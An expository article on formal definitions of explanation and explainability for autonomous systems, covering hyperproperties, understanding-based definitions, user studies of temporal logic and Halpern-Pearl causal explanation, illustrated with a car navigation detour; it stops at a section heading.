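# Formal definitions of explanation and explainability for autonomous agents

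## What does it mean to treat explainability as a property of a system?

A system is explainable if it can give the people who deal with it the information they need to understand what it does. The term applies to many kinds of software, but demand is strongest for autonomous agents, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and hiring systems, which act without a person approving each step. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists end users, domain experts, technicians, regulators and, in some cases, lawyers or investigators as people who may want this information. The European Union's AI Act and the engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021 both call for this kind of transparency. However, *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds that no universally applicable definition of explainability exists, and cites an analysis that found the AI Act's rules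 too abstract to yield specific metrics. Formal definitions are meant to let an engineer or a program test a system for explainability as they would for any other property.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) uses the example of a car navigation system that has to find the quickest way home. Its route leaves the freeway, follows a slower road, and rejoins the freeway at the next junction. The detour looks silly to the driver, but it avoids an accident on the skipped stretch. The system had received a message about the accident over the Traffic Message Channel, a broadcast service for traffic news.

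To explain the detour, the system could print its message log. An engineer could find the reason there, but the average driver could not. An accident symbol at the right place on the map would probably be enough for the driver. The system could also display a line about the scenery on the slower road, which the driver would easily understand, but it would be false.

There are three separate questions to ask about explanations. The first is whether an explanation is valid, meaning that it gives the real reason. The log and the symbol do this, but the scenery does not. The second is whether the explanation is well presented for the person who gets it, as the log is for the engineer but not for the driver. The third is whether the system makes an explanation available whenever somebody needs one. The answer depends on every drive the system could produce, so nobody can settle it by studying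 the log, the symbol or this one drive. Only the third question treats explainability as a property of the system, and *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) points out that it has had much less attention than validity.

The explanandum is what somebody wants explained, here the detour. The explanans is the content that explains it, here the accident. The explainee is the person or agent who receives the explanation, here the driver. An explainability requirement specifies what must be explainable, to whom and when, and a system either meets it or doesn't. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) build their requirements from these parts in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, and also specify what kind of explanans counts.

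Bohlender and Köhl offer a partial system-level definition. A system is explainable, with respect to an explanandum and a target group, if some means is able to produce an explanation of that explanandum for that group. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert. This makes explainability relative, which seems right: the same car can be explainable to engineers but not to drivers. But "able to produce" is a weak condition. A car would seem to pass even if its manufacturer needed several days to provide an engineer who could interpret the log. Bohlender and Köhl grant that a critic may want the means to produce the explanation when the explainee asks for it, but they leave this complication for later work.

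Leue and colleagues list separate requirements for producing an explanation at all and for its presentation, content, correctness and timing. One of their examples shows why timing needs its own requirement. Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The notification is true and clear, but it comes too late to be much use to him. Whether Bob's machine counts as explainable therefore depends on the timing requirement, which is hard to state precisely in ordinary prose.

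### Runs, and statements about time

Verification researchers start from a transition system, which is a model consisting of states and the permitted steps between them. A toy model of the navigation system needs only a few facts, each true or false at any moment: *message* (an accident message arrives), *exit* (the car leaves the freeway), *symbol* (the map shows an accident symbol) and *home* (the car is home). Each run of the model leaves a trace, the record of which facts are true at each step. The drive with the detour might leave this one:

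| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts | none | message | exit, symbol | none | home |

Traces in this literature are usually infinite, so a drive that ends just repeats its last step forever.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about such traces. Three of its operators do most of the work in what follows.

- always (exit → symbol)
  At every step, if the car leaves the freeway, the map shows the symbol. This is true of the trace above, and a single exit without a symbol would make it false.
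- eventually home
  At this step or a later one, the car is home. This is true at step 0, because of step 4.
- once message
  At this step or an earlier one, a message arrived. This is false at step 0 and true at step 2.

Past operators such as "once" do not make the logic more expressive, but "once" is convenient because the explanans usually occurs before the explanandum.

Bob's coffee machine shows why precision is useful. The machine meets the requirement "always (failed → eventually notified)", but so would a machine that notified him ten years later. Without "eventually", the requirement becomes "always (failed → notified)", which the machine does not meet because the notification is due at the same step where the order fails.

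Model checking automatically tests whether every run of a model satisfies a formula. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes the parts of a typical tool: a language for the specification, a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the state space exhaustively. When the formula fails, most tools also output a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. For the navigation system, this would be a drive on which the car leaves the freeway and the map shows nothing. The lecture emphasizes this feature and notes that some people use model checking solely for it.

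The check has two limitations. First, the number of states grows very fast as a system gets bigger. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so thirty on/off switches already give about a billion. Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion the major problem of the field. Second, the check covers only the model, so if the engineer left out some way in which the real map display can fail, the check will miss it.

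### One run or many

A checker can test "always (exit → symbol)" on each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a requirement a trace property. Formally, a trace property is a set P of traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies it if every trace in T is also in P, written T ⊆ P. The paper's example is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single run that breaks this rule is enough to show that the program violates it.

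Some requirements cannot be checked one run at a time. For example, "in each run, the mean response time is under a second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is under a second" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set H of sets of traces. A system with trace set T satisfies it if T ∈ H. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, so the interesting cases are those that require comparing runs.

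The idea came from computer security. Noninterference, a classic confidentiality policy, requires that the commands of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. Testing this requires comparing a run with another run that lacks those commands. Standard temporal logics cannot express the comparison, since their formulas refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) therefore added quantifiers over runs, so that a formula can begin "for every run π and every run π′" and then compare the two. A later survey, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), lists knowledge, information flow and robustness among the concepts that cannot be judged from individual runs. Knowledge is the concept that connects explainability to hyperproperties.

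### Why "the driver knows why" takes several runs

The formula "always (exit → symbol)" is not sufficient as the explainability requirement for the navigation system. A system that shows an accident symbol at every junction, whether or not there is an accident, satisfies the formula on every run, but the driver learns nothing from the symbol.

To see what is missing, add two more runs to Bohlender and Köhl's example, and compare a plain map with one that marks accidents.

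| Run | What happens | Driver sees (plain map) | Driver sees (map with symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An accident message arrives and the car takes the detour | detour | detour, symbol |
| B | No message arrives, but faulty map data lists the freeway section as closed and the car takes the detour | detour | detour |
| C | No message arrives, the map data is sound and the car stays on the freeway | no detour | no detour |

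Suppose run A happens. With the plain map, the driver cannot tell it from run B. She may guess correctly that there is an accident, but she does not know it, because an observer knows a statement only if it holds on every run she cannot tell apart from the actual one. With the symbols, she can rule out run B. Run C supports the word "why". It is a counterfactual run, which shows what would have happened had something been different. In this case, the car would have stayed on the freeway without the message.

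Now suppose a software update makes the map use the same symbol for closed roads, so that run B shows one too. Every step of run A stays the same, including the message, the detour and the symbol, but the driver no longer knows why the car left the freeway. Somebody who examined only run A could not detect the problem.

A second formula, "always (symbol → once message)", would ensure that the symbol appears only if an accident message has arrived. With both formulas in force, a driver who sees the symbol can rule out run B, and a model checker can test each formula run by run. For a particular display, this may well take less work than comparing runs. But the formulas are specific to one design. A car that announced the accident out loud would violate the first formula and explain the detour just as well. The formulas also guarantee only that the driver knows a message arrived, not that the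 driver knows it caused the detour. The general requirement is that whenever the car leaves the freeway, the driver knows why, regardless of the display, and testing that requires comparing runs.

Even the older question of validity involves some comparison. Bohlender and Köhl count an explanation as faithful only if it carries information about the explanandum, which they understand counterfactually. A road map carries information about the roads because the map would have been different if the roads had connected differently. An accident symbol that appears whether or not there is an accident fails this test, even when there happens to be one.

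Finkbeiner and colleagues make the same point about knowledge with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step until somebody bids. Bidder 1 bids at the third step and loses to Bidder 2, who bid at the second. Bidder 1 would have won by bidding at the first step, and could have won with luck by bidding at the second, since the system breaks ties at random. But in the blind version of the auction, Bidder 1 sees only their own bids, their own result and the auctioneer's moves. A run in which Bidder 2 bids at the first step would look the same to Bidder 1, and in that run only a bid at the first step could have helped. So Bidder 1 does not know what lost them the auction, though they would know in the public version, where all bids are visible.

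The blind and the public auction have exactly the same runs and differ only in who observes what. A model for checking explainability therefore needs a list of the facts each agent can observe, as well as states and steps. The model also assumes that agents know every run the system could produce and never forget an observation, which is not true of real drivers.

As a system property, explainability is nearly the opposite of noninterference, the security property that certain information does not reach an observer. Explainability requires that information about causes does reach the observer. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore study what must hold across a system's runs for an explanation to be available whenever an agent needs one, rather than how to construct a good individual explanation.

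Their approach still needs some account of what the agent should come to know, and researchers disagree about this. The main definitions fall into six families.

- By understanding: an explanation is information that makes a typical member of its audience understand the explanandum.
- By cause: an explanation is what made the difference to the outcome in this particular case, such as the accident message.
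- By sufficient inputs: an explanation is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the agent's choice, whatever the other inputs are.
- By goals: an explanation consists of the goals, beliefs and plans from which the agent acted, such as the goal of getting home as fast as possible.
- By the user's expectations: an explanation is a correction to the user's picture of the situation, after which the agent's plan looks like the best one available.
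- By the observer's knowledge: an event is explainable to an observer if, whenever it happens, her observations are enough for her to know its cause.

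## Can an explanation be defined by the understanding it produces?

Researchers in requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do, define an explanation by its effect on the person who gets it. In Bohlender and Köhl's basic version, a representation E of some information is an explanation of an explanandum X for a target group G if and only if processing E makes any representative member of G understand X. By this definition, the navigation system's message log is an explanation for engineers but not for drivers.

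The word "representative" keeps the definition from failing because of one unusual person. An accident symbol explains nothing to drivers who cannot read maps, but Bohlender and Köhl consider only people with the background knowledge and abilities characteristic of the group. Somebody still has to decide which knowledge and abilities are characteristic. For example, a spoken explanation counts as an explanation for drivers only if a representative driver must be able to hear.

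Other definitions keep this core and change the parameters. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) was intended to prepare the way for certifying explainable software. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) derives its definition from 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its definition with a hospital robot. Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff added a goal in 2024, and Leue and colleagues merged several of these definitions in August 2026.

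| Definition | Audience | Context | Aspect separate from explanandum | Means of producing explanations | Goal | What the information must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlender and Köhl | target group | no | no | yes | no | make the group understand |
| Köhl and colleagues | target group | yes | yes | yes | no | make the group understand |
| Chazette and colleagues | addressee | yes | no | yes | no | enable the addressee to understand |
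| Bersani and colleagues | target group | yes | no | yes | no | make the explanandum interpretable |
| Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff | target group | yes | no | yes | yes | make the explanandum understandable |
| Leue and colleagues | target group | two contexts | no | yes | yes | contribute to understanding |

Context matters because understanding takes time and attention. An engineer can work through a message log at a desk but not while driving. Chazette and colleagues treat a context as a person, a system, a task and an environment interacting, and name time pressure and the stakes as likely influences on it. The separate "aspect" matters less. A driver may want to understand the reason for the detour or how much time it adds, but either can serve as the explanandum.

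The change from "make understand" to "contribute to understanding" has larger consequences. Leue and colleagues prefer the weaker wording because one message rarely settles a question, and people usually go back and forth until they are satisfied. However, the weaker wording makes the definition much easier to satisfy. A display that reads "route changed after new traffic data" would count as an explanation because it adds something to the driver's understanding, even though it leaves out the accident.

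The goal parameter also carries a risk, because a statement can meet the goal without producing understanding. Leue and colleagues mention customer satisfaction and trust as possible goals for their coffee machine. A false statement about the scenery might satisfy a driver. The definition still requires understanding, but a designer who surveys only satisfaction would not notice that it is missing.

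### From an explanation to an explainable system

All six definitions extend to systems roughly as Bohlender and Köhl's does, by requiring a means of producing the explanation. Most also require that the means work within a given context. The system itself may not have to produce anything. For example, engineers know at design time whether a driver can force the route to stay on the freeway, so they can make the car explainable on that point by putting the answer in a printed manual. A manual cannot cover the reason for today's detour, though, and Bohlender and Köhl expect that a means of explaining it would need deep access to the system's internals.

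A system is self-explainable if it is its own means of explanation or, in Bersani and colleagues' version, if it contains that means. Schwammberger (2024), in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, argues for building systems this way, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants to know why one room is still dirty. A defective sensor may have spoiled the robot's map, or a cable on the threshold may have blocked its way. The reason could lie in any component, so an explanation of the map-learning algorithm alone may miss it. Engineers also cannot write every explanation in advance, because the robot keeps learning while it runs.

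Leue and colleagues separate the system that explains from the system to be explained, and give each its own context. Bob's late notification came from a smart home app, so his coffee machine is explainable but not self-explainable. If the app goes offline, the machine works as before but is no longer explainable by that route, and an engineer who tested only the machine would miss the change.

The two contexts also let them define timing. If t_E is the time of the explanation and t_X the time of the explanandum, the explanation can come before (t_E < t_X), during (t_E = t_X) or after it (t_E > t_X). In one of their scenarios, a traffic management system tells a passenger named Alice about roadworks before her autonomous car changes its route, so she never has to wonder about the detour.

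### Correct explanations and good ones

So far, nothing in the table explicitly requires an explanation to be true. Bohlender and Köhl handle this by distinguishing information, which cannot be false, from a representation, which can misrepresent. Schwammberger makes the requirement explicit with two definitions:

- An internal explanation is correct if it can be deduced, for the given explanandum, from provably correct models of the system and descriptions of its environment.
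- An explanation is good if it stems from a correct explanation and measurably helps a target group understand the explanandum.

"Internal" here means a logical expression that a machine can process, such as because(brake, and(obstacle, obscured sensor)). Software would extract such expressions from the engineers' models of the system. A later step would turn this one into a sentence telling the owner that the robot braked because an obstacle was in the way and something was covering a sensor. Verification tools could check the expression, but finding out whether the sentence helps requires a study with users.

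Leue and colleagues include both ideas in their requirements, R0 to R9. R5 is correctness, and R6, goodness, combines correctness with measurable help. Timing (R7) and scope (R8) should be adaptable, where scope is whether an explanation covers one event or general behaviour. R9 requires models of the user, the context, the system and the explanation, because the other requirements rely on them.

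They then include goodness in the definition of an explanation, which must be "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. They support this mainly with a scenario in which the driver of an emergency vehicle approaches a junction he cannot see clearly and asks the traffic management system how to get through it quickly and safely. A clear but false answer would be dangerous, but he is asking for something closer to advice than to an explanation. The case study also has only two scenarios. Leue and colleagues concede that goodness is not necessary for something to be an explanation, but they include it because explanations based on false information are undesirable.

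Under the stricter definition, a system cannot give any explanation if nobody can prove its models correct, however helpful its output is. Leue and colleagues think that provably correct models of systems are achievable, but that models of the context always involve some idealisation. A model of the navigation system could establish that an accident message arrived and changed the route, but not that there is an accident on the road. Under this definition, the car may therefore display "accident reported ahead" but not "accident ahead".

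Correctness also does not guarantee relevance. A correct model of the car may imply that the engine was running when the car left the freeway, but that does not explain why it left. The condition that the deduction be "for" the explanandum has to exclude such cases, and Schwammberger does not say how. The framework involves searching for potential causes of the system's actions, so it already relies on an account of causation.

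### Does the definition only move the vagueness?

One objection is that "understanding" is no clearer than "explanation", so defining one by the other achieves little. Bohlender and Köhl accept that their definition shifts the vagueness to "understanding", but they think this is an improvement because psychologists and cognitive scientists already study understanding, and engineers have a working sense of what it is to understand a system. The definition also makes clear who has to determine what produces understanding. Engineers can judge for themselves what makes them understand a fault, but for ordinary drivers, the designer has to consult psychology or run studies. Bohlender and Köhl regard this work as part of applying the definition in a particular field, and they prefer to make the gap explicit.

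The reply seems to describe the remaining work correctly. It also means that a model checker cannot apply the definition by itself, because whether drivers understand a symbol depends on the drivers. The definition is a testable requirement only once someone supplies a measure of understanding.

Bohlender and Köhl add that a measure of understanding cannot rely only on whether people feel they understand. They suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can locate and fix a bug after reading the explanation. But they point out that an engineer who was handed the fix could pass this test without understanding the bug.

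Leue and colleagues define understanding by abilities, following work by Speith and others. A person understands an explanandum if and only if they have at least one understanding-related ability, and these range from recognising content to designing it. Abilities are easier to test than understanding in general. However, requiring only one is permissive, because a driver who recognises the accident symbol but cannot connect it to the detour would still count as understanding.

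Bersani and colleagues offer the most explicit measure. They first distinguish four levels of explainability. At level 1 the system ignores the need for explanations. At level 2 it recognises the need and records factors that may matter. At level 3 it explains a single case by the effects of those factors, and at level 4 it explains how they influence outcomes on average. In their hospital example, a nurse and a robot are each trying to reach the same medical kit first. A level 3 explanation might tell the nurse that, given their current positions, the robot's speed reduces the nurse's chance of getting there first more than any other factor. The levels grade what the system produces, so the nurse may still not understand a level 4 system's explanation.

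To cover this, they add a quality score Q and a threshold ε chosen by the people who receive the explanations. The explainability requirement is Q ≥ ε. They give two examples of how to fill in Q:

- The nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the average has to exceed 4.
- Several explanation programs explain the same case. If σ is the variance among their explanations, 1 − σ has to exceed 0.9.

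Neither example measures understanding. The nurse's rating records how good the explanations seem, which is the feeling that Bohlender and Köhl warn about. The variance records whether the programs agree, and they could all agree on an explanation that is wrong or that no nurse can follow. The threshold is still useful because a system can fail to meet it. Chazette and colleagues point to questionnaires and usability tests as established ways to find out what someone understands. A score from a test with right and wrong answers would be a better candidate for Q.

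### Do people understand formally correct descriptions?

Researchers have run tests of this kind on formal specifications. Many papers call these specifications interpretable because they are precise and, unlike a neural network, consist of statements with a defined meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

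They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with a specification of the robot team's moves in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a formula might require a robot's height to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

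Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly when they saw indented English text or a decision tree instead of the formula, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is a dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan.

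The results are also evidence against using ratings to measure understanding. Participants tended to prefer the English text but did no better with it. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. If a company had asked them to rate the specifications from 1 to 5, it could easily have concluded that they understood the specifications.

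Test results can depend heavily on which ability the test measures. In an older study that Siu and colleagues summarise, students in a course on formal specification interpreted symbols of the specification language Z correctly 89% of the time. The figure fell to 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations, so a test of symbol recognition alone would have overstated their understanding.

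Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether working more actively with the specifications would help. Their 55 participants judged ten pairs of specifications and maps in a simpler game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked that the runs met the specification.

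| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent and may have directed their attention to the wrong place, since three winning runs do not show that every run wins. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly accepted an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn runs that met it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the exception.

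Participants in these experiments had a harder task than understanding most explanations. They had to consider every run that a specification allowed, and Hurley and colleagues' specifications contained 43 to 97 symbols. Schwammberger's expression about the braking robot is much shorter and concerns one event. Siu told MIT News that interpretability might hold "in some restricted and abstract sense", though not for practical validation. People may therefore still understand a short statement of a cause, but the results show that precision and logical correctness are no substitute for testing whether they do.

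People can do much better when the task or the presentation changes. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used the ASQ-IT tool to ask about a simulated driver's behaviour through temporal-logic queries. They did well at both formulating and interpreting the queries. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring constraints on the run.

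Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, replaced formulas with examples. Their tool, PICK, takes several candidate formulas, finds concrete cases where their results differ, and asks the user to accept or reject each case until at most one candidate is left. They tested it on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, with 50 people in each condition. On a puzzle about strings of a's and b's, 22% of those who chose directly from a list of candidates got the right one, compared with 60% using PICK with the list visible and 72% with it hidden. On a problem about dates, 26% of those choosing from the list noticed that no candidate was correct, compared with 70% and 66% in the two PICK conditions. For variable names, the tool made no significant difference. In a separate study on temporal logic,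 novices using PICK did as well as people with training.

These participants were checking a rule against what they wanted, which is different from finding out why an agent acted. But the results support Bohlender and Köhl's distinction between information and its representation, since well-chosen examples helped where the formulas themselves often did not. The results also reveal a problem with the wording of Bohlender and Köhl's definition. Even in the best regular-expression result, 84% on a problem about clock times, 16% of participants were wrong. If an explanation has to make any representative member of the group understand, a presentation with that success rate fails. The designer could declare the people who got it wrong unrepresentative, but then almost any presentation would pass. Bersani and colleagues' threshold avoids this problem if the score comes from a test. For example,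 a navigation system would fail if fewer than 90% of a sample of drivers could say what the car would have done without the accident message.

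## When does a cause count as an explanation?

Most recent definitions of causation rest on counterfactuals, such as a driver's claim about what the car would have done without the accident message. These definitions go back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 defended the idea behind the "but for" test in law, that A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. To judge what would have happened, Lewis considers the closest possible worlds, those in which A is absent and as little else as possible differs from the actual world.

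The but-for test correctly identifies the accident message as a cause of the detour, but it is too broad. It also counts the running engine as a cause, because the car could not have left the freeway with its engine off.

The but-for test also misses some causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw was not a cause under the test. The same problem arises in any system with a backup. If a second sensor would have triggered the same braking slightly later, the sensor that actually triggered it does not count as a cause.

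### Structural causal models

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make counterfactuals precise with structural causal models. They first presented this approach in 2001, and the journal version followed in 2005. A model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a full set of these values is a context. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that determines its value. For the navigation system, four endogenous variables will do, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not:

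- M: an accident message arrives.
- F: faulty map data lists the freeway section as closed.
- S: the map shows an accident symbol.
- D: the car takes the detour.

The context fixes M and F. The other two equations are S = M and D = max(M, F), so the car takes the detour if there is a message or a faulty closure. In the earlier run A, there was a message and the map data was correct, so M = 1 and F = 0.

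An intervention, written [M ← 0], replaces the equation for M with M = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In run A this changes D to 0, while [S ← 0] leaves D at 1 because the symbol is not in the equation for D. The model therefore separates the message from the symbol, which watching the car could not do because the two always occur together. Halpern and Pearl note that the solution of the changed equations can serve as Lewis's closest world. This removes the need to judge similarity case by case, but it requires the equations to be right.

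### The clauses of actual cause

In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given model and context if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of variables, such that φ would be false if X had the values x′ and the variables in W kept their actual values.
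- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 is the main condition. If W is empty, it is the but-for test. Suzy's throw fails that test, but AC2 also allows some variables to be held fixed. The model must include a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, which it does only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. In the actual situation, Billy's rock doesn't hit. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle without it, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

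The 2005 version differs only in AC2, which also allows the variables in W to take values they did not actually have, so one may imagine that Billy never threw. On its own, this change would make Billy's throw a cause too, because one could also imagine that Suzy never threw. The 2005 version therefore adds a second requirement to AC2. As long as X keeps its actual values, φ must stay true when any of the variables in W take their imagined values and any of the remaining variables return to their actual ones. Both versions give the same result in the rock-throwing example, but they differ on some other cases that Halpern discusses.

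| Candidate cause | Outcome | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | bottle shatters | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | bottle shatters | not a cause | not a cause |
| A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned | the drinker survives | cause | only part of a cause |
| One vote for B in a 17–2–0 election | A wins | cause | not a cause |

The results in the third column come from imagined situations, such as one in which an assassin did poison the coffee. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) tried to repair the 2005 version by adding a theory of what is normal, so that far-fetched situations would not count. Freezing variables at their actual values is simpler and settles many of these cases without a theory of normality.

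Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on how the modeller chose the variables. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause of its arrival. If "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, the flip is a cause, because one can hold "did not go left" fixed and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track. Similarly, when a navigation system takes a car off the freeway and back on at the next junction, the choice of variables determines whether leaving the freeway was a cause of getting home. Halpern would appeal to normality, because a train that vanishes from both tracks is abnormal. He also admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition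 of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

### From a cause to an explanation

None of this excludes the running engine, which is an actual cause of the detour in every version. Halpern and Pearl exclude it by defining explanation relative to what the explainee already knows. Let K be the set of contexts the explainee considers possible. Then X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if it meets four conditions.

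- EX1: φ is true in every context in K, so the explainee accepts the explanandum as a fact.
- EX2: In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of φ. (A "sufficient cause" here meets AC1 and AC2 but need not be minimal.)
- EX3: X is minimal.
- EX4: X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so it would be news to the explainee.

The driver with the plain map sees the detour but cannot tell run A from run B, where faulty map data caused the detour, so her K contains these two contexts. The message meets all four conditions, so it is an explanation for her. The running engine fails EX4 because she knows that it was running. Halpern and Pearl exclude oxygen as an explanation of a forest fire in the same way.

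Under EX4, nothing counts as an explanation for an engineer who has read the message log, because K then contains only run A. The message still caused the detour, but it is not an explanation for someone who already knows about it. Halpern and Pearl consider the objection that people do say "Aha, that explains it!" after they have found something out. They reply that the fact was an explanation relative to what the person knew just before.

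The basic definition does not require an explanation to be true. Faulty map data also meets all four conditions for the driver, although the data is sound on run A. Halpern and Pearl add that one can easily require an explanation to hold in the actual context, and anyone who uses the definition to test a real system should include that requirement.

Sometimes the explainee knows the facts but not how they are connected. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows he worked with asbestos but not that it causes lung cancer needs to hear about the causal link, whereas a doctor who knows the link needs to hear about Mr. Johansson's job. In the general definition, an explanation is therefore a pair of a statement about the causal model and a set of facts. A driver who heard about the accident on the radio may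 only need to know that her car reroutes itself after accident messages.

The definition is also easy to game. If a television sometimes loses its picture for reasons outside the model, the failure may have no explanation. But if the modeller adds an endogenous variable for the unknown influence, that variable can become one. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain otherwise inexplicable events. A manufacturer could do the same by logging "fault 17" whenever its software misbehaves for unknown reasons.

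*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) sets out Halpern's 2016 revision of the definition, which adds the requirement that setting X to x produce φ in every context in K. The revision also drops the conditions that the explainee already accepts φ and doesn't yet know X = x, so the message now counts as an explanation for the engineer with the log. K can also include contexts in which φ never happened. Suppose the car has a route lock that keeps it on the freeway whatever messages arrive, and K includes a context with the lock on. The message alone then doesn't guarantee the detour, so the explanation must also include the fact that the lock was off. The 2005 version seems suited to choosing what to tell a particular person, and the 2016 version to giving something closer to a complete reason, as in a report.

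*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) shows how a guarantee of this kind can mislead people who act on it. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal three tenths of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 therefore has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. Suppose the bank tells her that her income and deposit are enough. She spends 20,000 of her savings, thinking she will still get the loan, and the bank turns her down. The guarantee was true only as long as nobody changed her savings directly.

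One reply is to accept only facts that guarantee the outcome whatever happens to the other variables. Savings of 45,001 would qualify, since five times that amount is enough by itself. Beckers thinks this is stricter than necessary. His definition still counts income and deposit as an explanation, provided the explanation also names the variables that must be left alone, in this case the savings. This addition is small and seems well worth making for autonomous agents, whose users often intervene after hearing an explanation. However, the definition assumes a complete and correct causal model of the relevant part of the world, and Beckers concedes that such models are hard to obtain.

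### Why this rather than that?

The driver expected to stay on the freeway, so her full question is "Why the detour rather than the freeway?" Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, argues from work in philosophy and psychology that people generally ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, which is often left unstated. A good answer gives only the causes that differ between P and Q.

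Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X = x is part of an actual cause of the fact P, and X = y would be part of a cause of the foil Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. Every variable in X must have different values in x and y, and X must include as many such variables as possible. For a contrastive explanation, Miller adds conditions like Halpern and Pearl's: the explainee accepts that P happened and Q did not, she does not already know the pair, and the pair contains nothing unnecessary.

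In Miller's example, a program classifies an image as a bee. In its model, bees and flies both have six legs, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The six legs are an actual cause of the output "bee", since with eight legs the output would have been different. But the answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" is the stinger and the number of wings, not the legs. For the driver, the contrastive cause is the pair ⟨M = 1, M = 0⟩, meaning that a message arrived and the car would have stayed on the freeway if none had. If the foil is impossible, there is no contrastive cause. Miller thinks this is right, because someone who asks why the car did not fly home needs to hear that it can't fly.

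He also covers questions that compare two events that really happened, such as "Why did the car take the detour today but not last Monday?" The two events can come from different models. If the manufacturer updated the software in between, the explanation can be a changed equation instead of a changed fact.

Miller built his definition on Halpern and Pearl's 2005 account, but *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates it so that it also works with other definitions of explanation. Roughly, one finds partial explanations of the fact and of the foil and keeps the variables whose values differ. The paper describes this as both a strength and a weakness, since the restatement is simpler but treats non-contrastive explanation as more basic. A contrast narrows down what to tell the driver, but anyone applying Miller's definition still has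 to choose between the 2005 and 2016 versions.

### Causes that take time

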